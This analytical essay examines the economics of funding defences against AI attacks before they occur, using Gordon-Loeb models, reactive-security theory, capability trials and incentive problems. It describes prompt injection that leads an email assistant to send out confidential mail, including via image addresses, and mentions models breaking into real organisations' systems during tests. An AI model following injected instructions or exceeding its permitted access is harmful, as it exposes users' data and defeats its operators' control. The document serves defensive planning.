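Suppose a careful thief succeeds half the time, gains $20,000 from each success, and faces a 1% chance per attempt of a punishment equivalent to losing $200,000. She makes $8,000 per attempt on average. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw she exploits, the flaw is worth $160,000 to her. If the chance is 10%, it is worth $80,000. When finding such a flaw costs $100,000, the search is worthwhile for her in the first case but not the second. Poor detection therefore makes the attack more profitable, as well as making a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

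Thieves can also automate an attack and hit many targets at once, before anyone has time to release a patch. Schechter and Smith saw several drawbacks for the thief. Many break-ins at once are easy to notice, and the program has to identify valuable files without a person's guidance, perhaps by file type. Email assistants make this second problem easier to overcome. In the Copilot attack, the assistant itself looked up the confidential material, so a thief could use the victim's own software to find what was worth stealing.

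The defender has to guess most of the numbers in all these calculations. If the success rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and the gain per mailbox anywhere from $500 to $20,000, the thief's income from 2,000 companies could be anywhere from $1,000 to $2 million. Almost any plausible cost falls inside that range. An attack can also be profitable and still not happen, because thieves have other options. If stealing passwords brings in more for less work, they will keep doing that.

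The condition is more useful for judging the direction of change. The firm may not know whether the attack is profitable today, but it can tell that g rose when a new version of the assistant gained access to the payroll system, and that N rose when a competitor adopted the same product. Neither change would show up in a count of incidents until later.

The condition also applies only to people who attack for money. Schechter and Smith point out that a competitor or a terrorist may benefit from the damage itself, even if they steal nothing they can sell. A competitor may also care about only one target and not need to spread the cost across several.

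### Gartner's forecast

Firms that can't estimate the danger themselves often use someone else's estimate. One such estimate, Gartner's prediction for 2022, exists in two versions. Maddox (2019) reported from a Gartner conference that the analyst David Cearley expected poisoning, model theft and adversarial examples to feature in 30% of "all cyberattacks", and Apruzzese and colleagues quote a similar version. But Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), which Cearley edited, gives the figure as 30% of "all AI cyberattacks".

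The first version was almost certainly wrong. Few such attacks are on record and many go unrecorded, but the unrecorded ones could hardly make up nearly a third of all cyberattacks worldwide.

The second version depends on what counts as an AI cyberattack. If the term means only attacks on AI systems, the three methods cover most of what researchers were studying at the time, and 30% looks low. But Gartner's page on the subject also describes criminals using machine learning to write convincing phishing emails. If those count, 30% was probably much too high. Nobody seems to have published a count under either definition.

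Gartner's later survey doesn't show whether the forecast was right. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* reports that 41% of organisations in the survey had experienced an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by an insider and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. Neither category matches the three methods in the forecast. The same article repeats the 30% prediction without a date, so nobody could show that version to be wrong.

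Gartner (2026) has since also predicted that by 2029 over half of successful cyberattacks on AI agents will exploit access control weaknesses and prompt injections. This is clearer about what it counts, but it still gives only a share, so it could come true with ten successful attacks in a year or ten million, and the firm needs to know which. A more useful forecast would be that by the end of 2027 at least three companies will have publicly confirmed the theft of email through an AI assistant. A forecaster could put a probability on that, and anyone could check the result.

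### Capability tests

Defenders can't wait to count incidents of some attacks, such as a person jailbreaking an AI model, or using one without safeguards, to get help with making a biological weapon. Developers have therefore turned to capability tests, which measure what an AI system could help an attacker do. Many of these tests are written questions about biology, which recent models answer better than experts do. High scores don't prove that a beginner could do the laboratory work with a chatbot's help.

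Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

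The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

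The participants' experience is consistent with a modest effect. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the people using the models came to think the models helped less, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

"No significant difference" is weak evidence here because so few people in either group finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a model making beginners five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, because the interval ends at 2.62.

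The trial also gives a rare check on expert judgement. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Both figures were too high. This is a reason to be careful with expert estimates of dangers that have produced no incidents to count, though a single trial cannot show that experts usually overestimate.

Hong and colleagues list several parts of the real problem that their trial left out. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. Both simplifications made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the participants were ordinary novices with four hours of training in how to use AI, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also used the models available in mid-2025, with GPT-5 added only for about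 the last two weeks, so its result cannot be carried over to the models of late 2026.

### Thresholds

Developers can't wait for a trial like this before every release. In July 2025, while the participants were still in the laboratory, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the user's behalf. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI decided to treat it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and called the rating precautionary. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that the rating led to safeguards such as refusing suspicious prompts and flagging possibly unsafe requests for experts to review. OpenAI's *GPT-5*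 system card gives the same reason for the same rating.

The trial does not prove that OpenAI overreacted, because the company based its rating on what it could not rule out. This is much like basing a decision on the upper end of the trial's interval, and a multiplication by 2.62 might well count as meaningful help. OpenAI's threshold gives no number, and Hong and colleagues observe that experts have not agreed on how much help is meaningful. Because the rating was precautionary, it is also not evidence that the model was dangerous.

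By 2026 test results were more worrying. In June, Anthropic assessed its model Mythos 5 and treated it as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. This last point may be the most important, and it is not apparent from the CB-2 judgement alone. The trial has little bearing on it, since its participants were beginners.

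In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It described CB-2 as the point at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. This is difficult to test because researchers would need both those experts and a safe task hard enough to challenge them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May, before either version of Mythos 5 came out.

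Better tests would still not measure whether anyone intends to attack. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour to try, but outside the laboratory, the number of attacks depends on how many people want to make a weapon, how many of them start, and how many of those succeed. A capability test measures only part of the last step. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the result could be a catastrophe if a thousand people try, but there will be no attacks if nobody does.

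The steps also affect one another. People who would once have thought an attack was beyond them may try one if they believe a model can guide them, even if they overestimate its help. The condition for a profitable attack is of little use here, because someone who wants mass death is not after income. Schechter and Smith add that terrorists are likely to think they have less to lose if caught.

The firm with the email assistant is in an easier position. It can assume that some people want to steal valuable information, and it can hire testers to try to make the assistant hand over a mailbox. If they succeed, the firm learns something about s. It still has to judge whether thieves who already make a living from stolen passwords will bother to learn a new method, and how soon.

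## Deciding whether to invest now or wait for the first attacks

A firm that defends its email assistant this year may waste the money, because thieves may keep stealing passwords instead. If it waits for the first theft, it will know much better what to defend against, but the stolen mailbox may be its own. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this choice in several ways, and their models support waiting more than most security advice does, but only under conditions that the firm does not yet meet.

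### Sizing the budget

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. Their model starts with the expected loss, which is the product of the probability t that someone attacks during the period, the probability v that an attack succeeds against the existing defences (the vulnerability), and the loss λ if it does. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that a thief attacks its assistant this year and a 50% chance that an attack succeeds, which would cost the firm $2 million (all the figures for the firm are illustrative). The expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $200,000.

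The firm also needs a breach function, S(z, v), which gives the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent an extra z on security. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always helps, but that each dollar helps less than the one before. The net benefit of spending z is then:

[v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z

The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

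Gordon and Loeb study two classes of breach function, one of which is v/(αz + 1)ᵝ, where v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing, z is the amount it spends, and α and β describe how well the spending works. If β is 1 and α is 0.00001, spending $100,000 halves the probability that an attack succeeds. The firm's best budget is then about $41,400. Spending that much lowers the thief's chance of success from 50% to about 35% and reduces expected losses by $58,600. Spending another $41,400 would reduce them by only $32,000 more.

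That budget is 21% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that for both of their classes of breach function, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The limit is easiest to derive from a simpler function that shares it. If each dollar removes the same small proportion a of the remaining risk, then S = v × e⁻ᵃᶻ, and the best budget is ln(x)/a, where x is a multiplied by the expected loss. As a share of the expected loss this is ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e when x equals e. The defence is too weak to be worth buying when x is 1 or less, while a small budget removes nearly all the risk when x is very large.

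The firm doesn't know its expected loss. Depending on how it interprets its clean record, it could put the annual probability of a theft at anything from 1% to 46%. The ceiling of 37% of expected loss therefore ranges from about $7,400 to $338,000, so the head of security and the finance director could each use the model to justify the budget they already preferred. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. The ceiling has still become a rule of thumb, and Active Cyber (2026), a trade website, describes the model as a widely applied benchmark for planning security investment.

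### Exceptions to the 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not by finding functions that meet all the assumptions but for which the optimal spending is up to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped the technical requirement that the function's second derivative be continuous, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100%.

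Willemson modelled threats that a company can remove completely for a finite sum b. Spending z lowers the probability of a breach from v to v(1 − z/b)ᵏ, which reaches zero at z = b and stays there. When k is only slightly above 1, each dollar reduces the probability almost as much as the one before, so a company that has reason to start spending usually has reason to spend nearly all of b.

Some defences for an email assistant might work like this. Suppose the firm could have an employee approve every message that the assistant wants to send to a stranger, at a cost of $150,000 a year, and that this would stop the thefts entirely. Checking half the messages would stop half of them. If the annual probability of a theft is 11%, the expected loss is $220,000 and the firm should buy the whole defence, even though it costs 68% of the expected loss. (A thief who used the image trick from the Copilot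 attack would get round it, so a real approval step would be worth less.)

According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved that the ceiling holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article on the model, also notes that the 37% rule has exceptions. A firm that wants to use the rule should therefore ask whether its defence works gradually, like extra hours spent reviewing logs, or provides most of its benefit only once it is complete.

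Gordon and Loeb's second class of breach function, in which S is v raised to the power αz + 1, gives a less intuitive result. With the same α, t and λ, the best budget is zero if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Suppose the assistant obeys 90% of well-written malicious emails. Spending $100,000 to make it harder to fool would lower that to 81% and save only $36,000. The firm would do better to spend the money elsewhere, such as on limiting what a fooled assistant can reach.

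The original model also assumes that the benefits of security spending end with the period. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extends it to equipment, software and skills that last for years. In this version, a company should add to these assets until the last dollar's worth saves r + δ dollars a year, where r is the return it could earn elsewhere and δ is the share of their value that the assets lose each year. If r is 5% and δ is 20%, the last dollar's worth needs to save only 25 cents a year. With the first breach function and the same $200,000 expected loss, the company should own defences worth about $183,000 and spend about $37,000 a year on maintaining them.

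That makes delay look more expensive, because each year without the defence is a year of lost savings, but how much more depends on how long the defence lasts. If the maker of the assistant changes its product so often that this year's filter is useless by next year, δ is close to 1 and the advantage over the original model disappears.

### Letting attackers find the weakest point

Even with a ceiling on its budget, the firm must still decide when to spend it. Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010) summarises a model of timing that they published a year earlier. In the model, a defender faces many possible attacks and can defend against each one separately. The attacker knows the cost of each attack and uses the cheapest undefended one, provided it is profitable. The defender only has estimates of those costs.

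In the example, the defender owns a system worth $1 million that earns 5%, or $50,000, in each round. There are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000. A successful attack takes $25,000 from the defender. Each defence costs $1,000, plus $100 for every other defence it has to work alongside.

If the defender knows all the attack costs, it should block the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less. The 11 defences cost $11,000, and the 55 pairs among them add $5,500, or $16,500 in total. The cheapest remaining attack costs $26,000, so the attacker stays away. The defender keeps $33,500 of its income, compared with $25,000 if it buys no defences and is attacked. The extra $8,500 is a 51.5% return on its security spending.

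Böhme and Moore then let the true costs vary around the defender's estimates. At an uncertainty of 1, a typical error is about as large as the difference in cost between one attack and the next. They compare a defender that must buy all its defences at the start with one that can add more after each round.

| Uncertainty | Defences, if all bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
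|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with only one chance to buy spends slightly more when it is slightly uncertain, because the attack it ranks twelfth may really cost less than $25,000, so a twelfth defence is worth having as insurance. When it is very uncertain, it does better to buy nothing and lose $25,000 every round. The attacker needs only one cheap attack that the defender has missed, and the defender can't afford to block everything. Fifteen defences would cost $25,500, more than the loss they are meant to prevent. It can afford fourteen, but if the ranking is unreliable, they will often leave a cheap attack open.

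A defender who can buy more later can instead start with the defences it is most sure of. Each attack then reveals a weak point, the defender closes it, and the attacker either moves to the next cheapest attack or stops. At an uncertainty of 1, this defender suffers more attacks than one who must buy everything at the start, but its return on security spending is 52.8%, compared with 31.2%. The reported returns imply that it keeps about $33,100 a round, almost as much as a defender with perfect knowledge, while the defender who buys everything at the start keeps about $30,800. At an uncertainty of 4 or 8, defence is worthwhile only because the defender can add to it after an attack.

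Böhme and Moore conclude that a company may be behaving rationally when it leaves some known weaknesses open, even if defences exist. However, they count only the company's own costs, not the harm its weak security does to others.

They compare the model with payment-card fraud in Britain. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected. But criminals began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the protections, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then gave customers devices that check PINs for online transactions. The banks had known about these routes but misjudged how quickly criminals would switch to them.

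### The cost of changing course

In the basic model, a defence costs the same whenever the defender buys it. But many real defences need a large initial investment that the firm can't recover if it later changes its mind. When Böhme and Moore add such sunk costs, a moderately uncertain defender who can react buys more protection at the start. If adding an approval step later would mean redesigning how staff work with the assistant, the firm has a reason to build the step in from the beginning.

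*The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) cites estimates that fixing a software problem during testing costs 50 to 177 times as much as fixing it while setting requirements, and that fixing it once the software is in use costs 100 to 1,000 times as much. These estimates are for software in general, and some defences for an AI assistant are much easier to add late. Blocking a web address, for instance, may take minutes. The estimates are more relevant to decisions about what the assistant can read and which actions it can take, because a company builds its other systems and habits around those decisions.

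Heitzenrater and colleagues also point out that a company can reduce its uncertainty before anyone attacks. They extend the weakest-link model to cover design reviews, code reviews and security testing during development, and find a higher return on security investment and lower costs after release. In Böhme and Moore's example, a defender with only one chance to buy gains nothing from security at an uncertainty of 4, but about $5,800 a round at an uncertainty of 1. A review that cut the uncertainty from 4 to 1 would therefore be worth up to about $5,800 a round, even if it fixed nothing.

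This weakens the case for simply waiting. In the model, waiting is useful because the firm learns where its weak points are, and a few weeks of testing may teach it some of this without a theft. Testers may find which malicious emails work on the assistant, but they can't tell the firm which of them a thief would prefer.

### Reacting without predicting

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a stronger case for reactive defence by proving that a defender who responds only to past attacks can, over a long enough period, do almost as well as one who knew every weakness from the start.

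They describe the system as an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state the attacker can bring the system into, and each arrow, or edge, is a step from one state to another. In a graph of the email assistant, one edge might lead from a delivered email to an assistant that is following the thief's instructions. Other edges might lead from there to contracts sent to a stranger or hidden in the web address of an image. Some of these states are worth money to the attacker.

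The defender divides a fixed budget, B, among the edges, and money spent on an edge makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. Each edge has an attack surface, which measures how hard it is to defend. Doubling the attack surface halves the effect of each dollar. The defender can never close an edge completely, so the aim is to make attacks unprofitable enough that attackers go elsewhere.

The reactive defender starts out knowing none of the edges, so it defends none of them. After each attack, it learns which edges the attacker used, increases their weights and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose two edges have equal attack surfaces and each use doubles an edge's weight. If attackers have used one edge twice and the other once, the weights are 4 and 2, so the first edge gets two-thirds of the budget. Barth and colleagues choose an increase large enough for the defender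 to learn from attacks but small enough to keep it from overreacting to the latest one.

Their Theorem 1 compares the attacker's average profit against this defender with her average profit against the best fixed defence, which can be one chosen with complete knowledge of the system. The difference is known as regret. For a graph with n edges, each with an attack surface of 1, the regret after T attacks is at most:

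B × √(ln n / 2T) + B × (ln n + 1) / T

Both terms shrink towards zero as T grows. The theorem holds for any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget, and even if she behaves irrationally.

With 20 edges, the bound is about 0.16B after 100 attacks and 0.04B after 1,000. After one attack it is 5.2B, which guarantees nothing. A defender with a budget of B can't raise the cost of any attack in this graph by more than B, so the regret can't exceed B even if the defender does nothing. The bound first falls below B at the eighth attack, by which time the firm with the email assistant might have lost eight mailboxes and $16 million.

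The theorem is also about the attacker's profit, which can be much smaller than the defender's loss. A thief may sell a stolen mailbox for $5,000 when the theft costs the firm $2 million. A reactive defence could be nearly as good as the best fixed one at making thefts unprofitable and still leave the firm with several losses it can't afford. This matters less for something like stolen card numbers, where a company can survive each theft and sees enough of them to learn from.

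The comparison is also a little unfair to proactive defenders, because the best fixed defence cannot change as the attacks do, although it starts with complete knowledge, which no real company has. Barth and colleagues say that similar results hold when the proactive defender may change its defence a fixed number of times. Even so, a real company that prepares in advance would normally keep learning from attacks, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a purely reactive company would match it.

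Barth and colleagues are more persuasive about how much a defender can lose by preparing for the wrong attacker. They imagine a star-shaped graph, in which edges lead from one starting point to many targets that are equally easy to defend. Only one target is worth anything to the attacker, and the defender doesn't know which, so a proactive defender has little choice but to divide the budget equally. With 20 targets, the valuable one gets a twentieth of the budget. The attacker then spends a twentieth of what she would have spent if the defender had known her aim, and her return on that spending is 20 times as high.

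A confident wrong guess is even worse, because a defender who spends the whole budget on one of the other 19 targets leaves the valuable one undefended. For instance, the firm might guard its payroll records and passwords when the thief works for a competitor and wants the firm's bid for a large contract. The reactive defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's motives because it can see what she goes after.

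In another of their examples, a software company finds five equally serious flaws in its product. A proactive plan would give all five the same resources, but if attackers have discovered only one, most of that effort will go on flaws that nobody is exploiting. Preparing for every published attack on AI systems has the same problem, because criminals may never use many of them. But if the company leaves the other four flaws unfixed, it risks attackers discovering them soon.

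### When waiting is defensible

The two arguments for waiting rest on similar conditions. Heitzenrater and colleagues list four for the weakest-link model: the defender is uncertain about which attacks are easiest, it can invest after seeing an attack, successful attacks are not catastrophic, and changing the defences costs relatively little. Barth and colleagues assume that the defender can survive several attacks, see how they happened and move its budget without penalty. A defender facing an attack not yet seen in practice can assume that the uncertainty condition holds. The case for waiting then depends on whether it could survive the first attacks, would detect them, and could move money quickly enough to stop the next ones.

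Whether the firm with the email assistant can survive the first attacks depends on its reserves. If it has $20 million, it can lose $2 million and carry on. If it has $3 million, it might survive one theft of that size but not two, and it would probably need to experience several to learn much. Some losses are also hard to put a figure on. If a client's secrets are stolen, the firm can't make them confidential again, whereas it can replace a stolen card number.

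The attacks could go unnoticed by the firm's staff and unrecorded in its logs. If people notice only one theft in five, the firm would lose five mailboxes, at a cost of $10 million, for each theft it could learn from. Meanwhile, it would still believe it had been right to wait.

Waiting through a year without attacks doesn't help much either, because it should barely change the firm's estimate of the danger. In both models that favour waiting, the defender learns only when attacks occur.

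Waiting for someone else to be attacked first would help the firm only if it heard of the theft and had time to respond. There are 26 similar deployments, counting the firm's own, so a thief who picked one at random would have only about a 4% chance of picking the firm's. But a thief whose email works on all 26 has little reason to attack them one at a time.

Speed matters more because attacks tend to come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) includes these bursts in a version of the Gordon-Loeb model that lets a company adjust its spending continuously. Each attack raises the rate of further attacks, and the increase then fades. In one of the paper's simulations, each attack directly triggers 0.6 more on average. Those trigger others in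 turn, so each initial attack leads to an average total of 2.5, including itself.

They report that a company that responds to these bursts does significantly better than one that fixes its spending in advance or assumes that attacks arrive independently. Their model is for organisations that face a massive number of attacks, and it needs an estimate of the background rate, so it can't predict when the first theft will come. But it suggests that the first reported theft should immediately raise the firm's estimate of its own risk. A finance department that takes three months to approve new spending would probably approve it too late for the worst of the burst.

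The firm therefore shouldn't wait in its present state, but it doesn't have to buy every defence. It can spend first on measures that make waiting safer. Better logs would help it detect an attack, restricting how much mail the assistant can read would limit the damage from a theft, and an emergency budget approved in advance would let it respond within days. If better logs cost $10,000 a year, they would fit under the 37% ceiling as long as the annual probability of a theft is above about 1.4%, which is close to the low end of the firm's estimates. The ceiling has exceptions, and logs alone don't prevent attacks, but they cost little compared with an unnoticed theft of several mailboxes.

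The firm has more reason to delay defences that depend on the details of the attack. A filter trained on malicious emails that its own testers invented may not recognise the ones that thieves eventually write. Once someone has captured a real malicious email, the same money will buy a better filter. The firm has much less to gain from postponing an approval step, because the step can stop a theft however the thief words the email, and adding it later may mean changing how the whole firm works.

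None of this reasoning applies to an attack that could kill many people, such as the release of a virus built with an AI model's help. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defence is unsuited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to use what the defender has learned. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses from their model. They assume that a company cares only about the average outcome, so that a certain loss of $20,000 is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $2 million. Few people would think this way about a loss they could not recover from, and Gordon and Loeb note that the best budget rises as the decision-maker becomes more averse to risk.

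The models therefore rule out waiting for the first catastrophe, but they don't determine how much to spend on preventing it. A developer can still wait for other kinds of evidence, such as a capability test that shows a model helping beginners, or the arrest of someone whose attempt failed. This is safe only if the evidence is likely to arrive before a successful attack and leave enough time to act. OpenAI did not wait for definitive evidence when it gave ChatGPT agent a "High" rating in biology. A good argument for that decision is that a catastrophe leaves no next round in which to fix the defences.

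The same loss can also be catastrophic for one defender and not for another. If the firm with the email assistant had only $1 million in the bank, a $2 million theft would bankrupt it. Other companies might learn a great deal from the theft, but the firm would no longer exist to change its defences.

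## Finding who will pay for a defence against an attack that has not happened

The calculations of the best security budget assume that the decision-maker bears the whole loss and gets the whole benefit. In practice, a defence that is well worth its price can still go unfunded, because much of the loss may fall on other people, a partner's weak security may make the spending useless, or a rival that skips the defence may get to market sooner. If the defence works, the head of security also has no attack to show the finance director as evidence that the money was needed.

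### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that someone's decision creates for others. Suppose the firm's mailbox contains its clients' contracts, and a leak would cost the clients $3 million on top of the firm's own $2 million (as before, all the firm's figures are illustrative). With the first of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions and β equal to 1, the best budget is

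(√(αL) − 1) / α

where L is the expected loss before any extra spending and α is 0.00001, as before. If the firm counts only its own losses, L is $200,000 and it should spend about $41,400. If it also counts its clients' losses, L is $500,000 and the best budget is about $123,600. The extra $82,200 would lower expected losses by about $130,000, but only $52,000 of that would be the firm's own. A finance director who is responsible only for the firm's money would be right to refuse it.

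### Two firms and one thief

A firm's safety can also depend on what other firms spend on defence. Suppose the firm shares a document store with a partner, and a thief who fools either firm's assistant can read both firms' documents. There is a 20% chance of an attack this year, and a successful one would cost each firm $2 million. Without defences, every attack succeeds, so each firm's expected loss is $400,000. A defence that always works costs $250,000 per firm.

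Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, give a general formula for such cases. Each player's expected loss is

p × L × (1 − s) × (1 − H)

where p is the probability of an attack, L is the loss, and s is the share of the loss that the player has guarded against on its own, for example by keeping backups. H is the protection that all the players' efforts produce together. It can be the average of their efforts, the lowest or the highest, depending on the kind of attack. For the two firms, the expected loss plus the price of any defence comes to:

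| How the defences combine | Both firms pay | Only one pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: the thief tries one firm at random | $250,000 each | $450,000 for the payer, $200,000 for the other | $400,000 each |
| Lowest: the thief tries both firms | $250,000 each | $650,000 for the payer, $400,000 for the other | $400,000 each |
| Highest: one firm's defence protects both | $250,000 each | $250,000 for the payer, nothing for the other | $400,000 each |

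When the thief picks a firm at random, each firm saves $50,000 by not paying, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse, and each ends up $150,000 worse off than if both had paid. This is free riding, which means enjoying protection without helping to pay for it.

When the thief tries both firms, neither can free ride on the other's defences, because one undefended firm is enough to let her in. Each firm should pay for a defence if it is confident that the other will, and not otherwise. A contract that lets each firm inspect the other's defences might provide enough confidence. When one defence protects both firms, such as a scanner on their shared store, it makes sense to buy one and split the bill, but each firm has a reason to wait for the other to offer.

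The firm can raise s without its partner's help by restricting how much of its own material the assistant and the shared store can reach. It then loses less, however careless the partner is. But this can make the shared problem worse, because a firm that halves its possible loss expects to lose only $200,000 without a defence, so it would no longer pay $250,000 for one, even if its partner did.

### Rivals who skip the cost

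Competition could discourage safety spending, because a rival that deploys its assistant without an approval step can start selling months earlier. One of the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought competition was a major reason chatbots tell users what they want to hear.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about companies that build products on someone else's model. Tsoy models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer.

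Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits, because some of the reward for being safer comes from taking rivals' customers. In an example using his profit formula, two firms sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale of similarity from 0 to 1) and have costs of 0.5 per unit, including the cost of accidents. If one firm cuts its costs to 0.45 by preventing accidents, its profit rises by 36% before it pays for the training, and its rival's falls by 13%. If both do so, each gains only 21%.

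The provider may spend too little on safety. Tsoy assumes that accidents damage the firms and not the provider, which benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. Those fees don't capture the full value of a safer model. The maker of an email assistant may be in the same position. It could protect every customer with one change, but it would receive only part of what that change is worth to them.

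Tsoy limits his model to lower-impact errors and assumes that firms know how much each additional investment will reduce accidents. With an attack nobody has seen, a firm can't tell how much its spending saves, but it can easily see that a rival got to market three months earlier. The usual worry that competition discourages spending on safety is therefore more convincing for unseen attacks than for everyday mistakes.

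### Why nobody asks for the money

Even a firm with no rivals, partners or clients would find it hard to tell whether a defence had prevented an attack or had been unnecessary. But many companies never get as far as arguing about this.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who built or supplied data for machine-learning systems in fields such as banking, online shopping and defence. They recruited the participants on a freelancing platform without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know about adversarial attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence.

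The first of three barriers that Mink and colleagues identify is weak motivation from employers and other institutions. Participants learned what their projects, qualifications and clients required, which almost never included attacks on models. One took courses in data privacy to satisfy big clients, which suggests that client requirements can motivate people to train. Those who wanted to learn about attacks found mostly research papers, which they struggled to apply.

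The second barrier was that participants couldn't assess the risk. Only one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. One participant believed attackers would need access to his company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, but attackers could probably have built them by querying the model through the interface the company offered to outsiders.

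The third was that organisations put other work first. Teams had short deadlines, worked in isolation from security specialists and did not know who was responsible for protecting the model. "In the companies that I work, nobody cares about this," one participant said. Another thought that a bank would reject any defence that made its model less accurate, because the bank would lose money. The participant who worked in defence said the necessary experts would cost millions of dollars a year.

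Extra money alone would not remove these barriers. If nobody at the firm is responsible for protecting the assistant from attacks, nobody will ask for money to defend it. Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from their small sample of mostly young men. Their participants also worked mainly on prediction and classification. Attacks on AI assistants have had far more publicity since 2023, so the people who build them are probably more aware of the danger now.

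The exception was again the participant in the defence industry, who said his team saw attacks on its models all the time and had to convince its data suppliers that the attacks were real. This fits the survey by Grosse and colleagues, which found a link between defences and past or expected attacks. Organisations that had used machine learning for longer also had more defences, but larger organisations did not, so a lack of staff may not be the main obstacle.

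The survey doesn't prove that attacks cause spending, because organisations with more defences may notice more attacks. The researchers also counted measures such as documentation alongside technical protections. But if spending follows expectations of an attack, it will usually be low before the first one. Only 17% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was likely or very likely, and about half thought it was unlikely.

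### Spending before and after an incident

Anthropic's response to its own security incidents looks like a clear case of a company putting resources into defence after harm has occurred. In July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In August, it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company could have moved them earlier, but had judged their product work more valuable. The incidents may have changed that judgement, or helped managers who already favoured the move win the argument.

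Other companies have spent money before any known harm. OpenAI's precautionary biology rating for ChatGPT agent was one example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 for similar reasons. That year, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. These documents often included measures that apply once a model reaches a certain threshold.

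So a test result, as well as an incident, can lead a company to fund a defence, especially if the company has decided in advance what it will do when a model fails. The firm with the email assistant could do the same on a smaller scale. Before hiring testers, the head of security and the finance director could sign an agreement that the firm will pay for the approval step if the testers steal a mailbox within a week. They would then find it much harder to dismiss a theft by testers as hypothetical.

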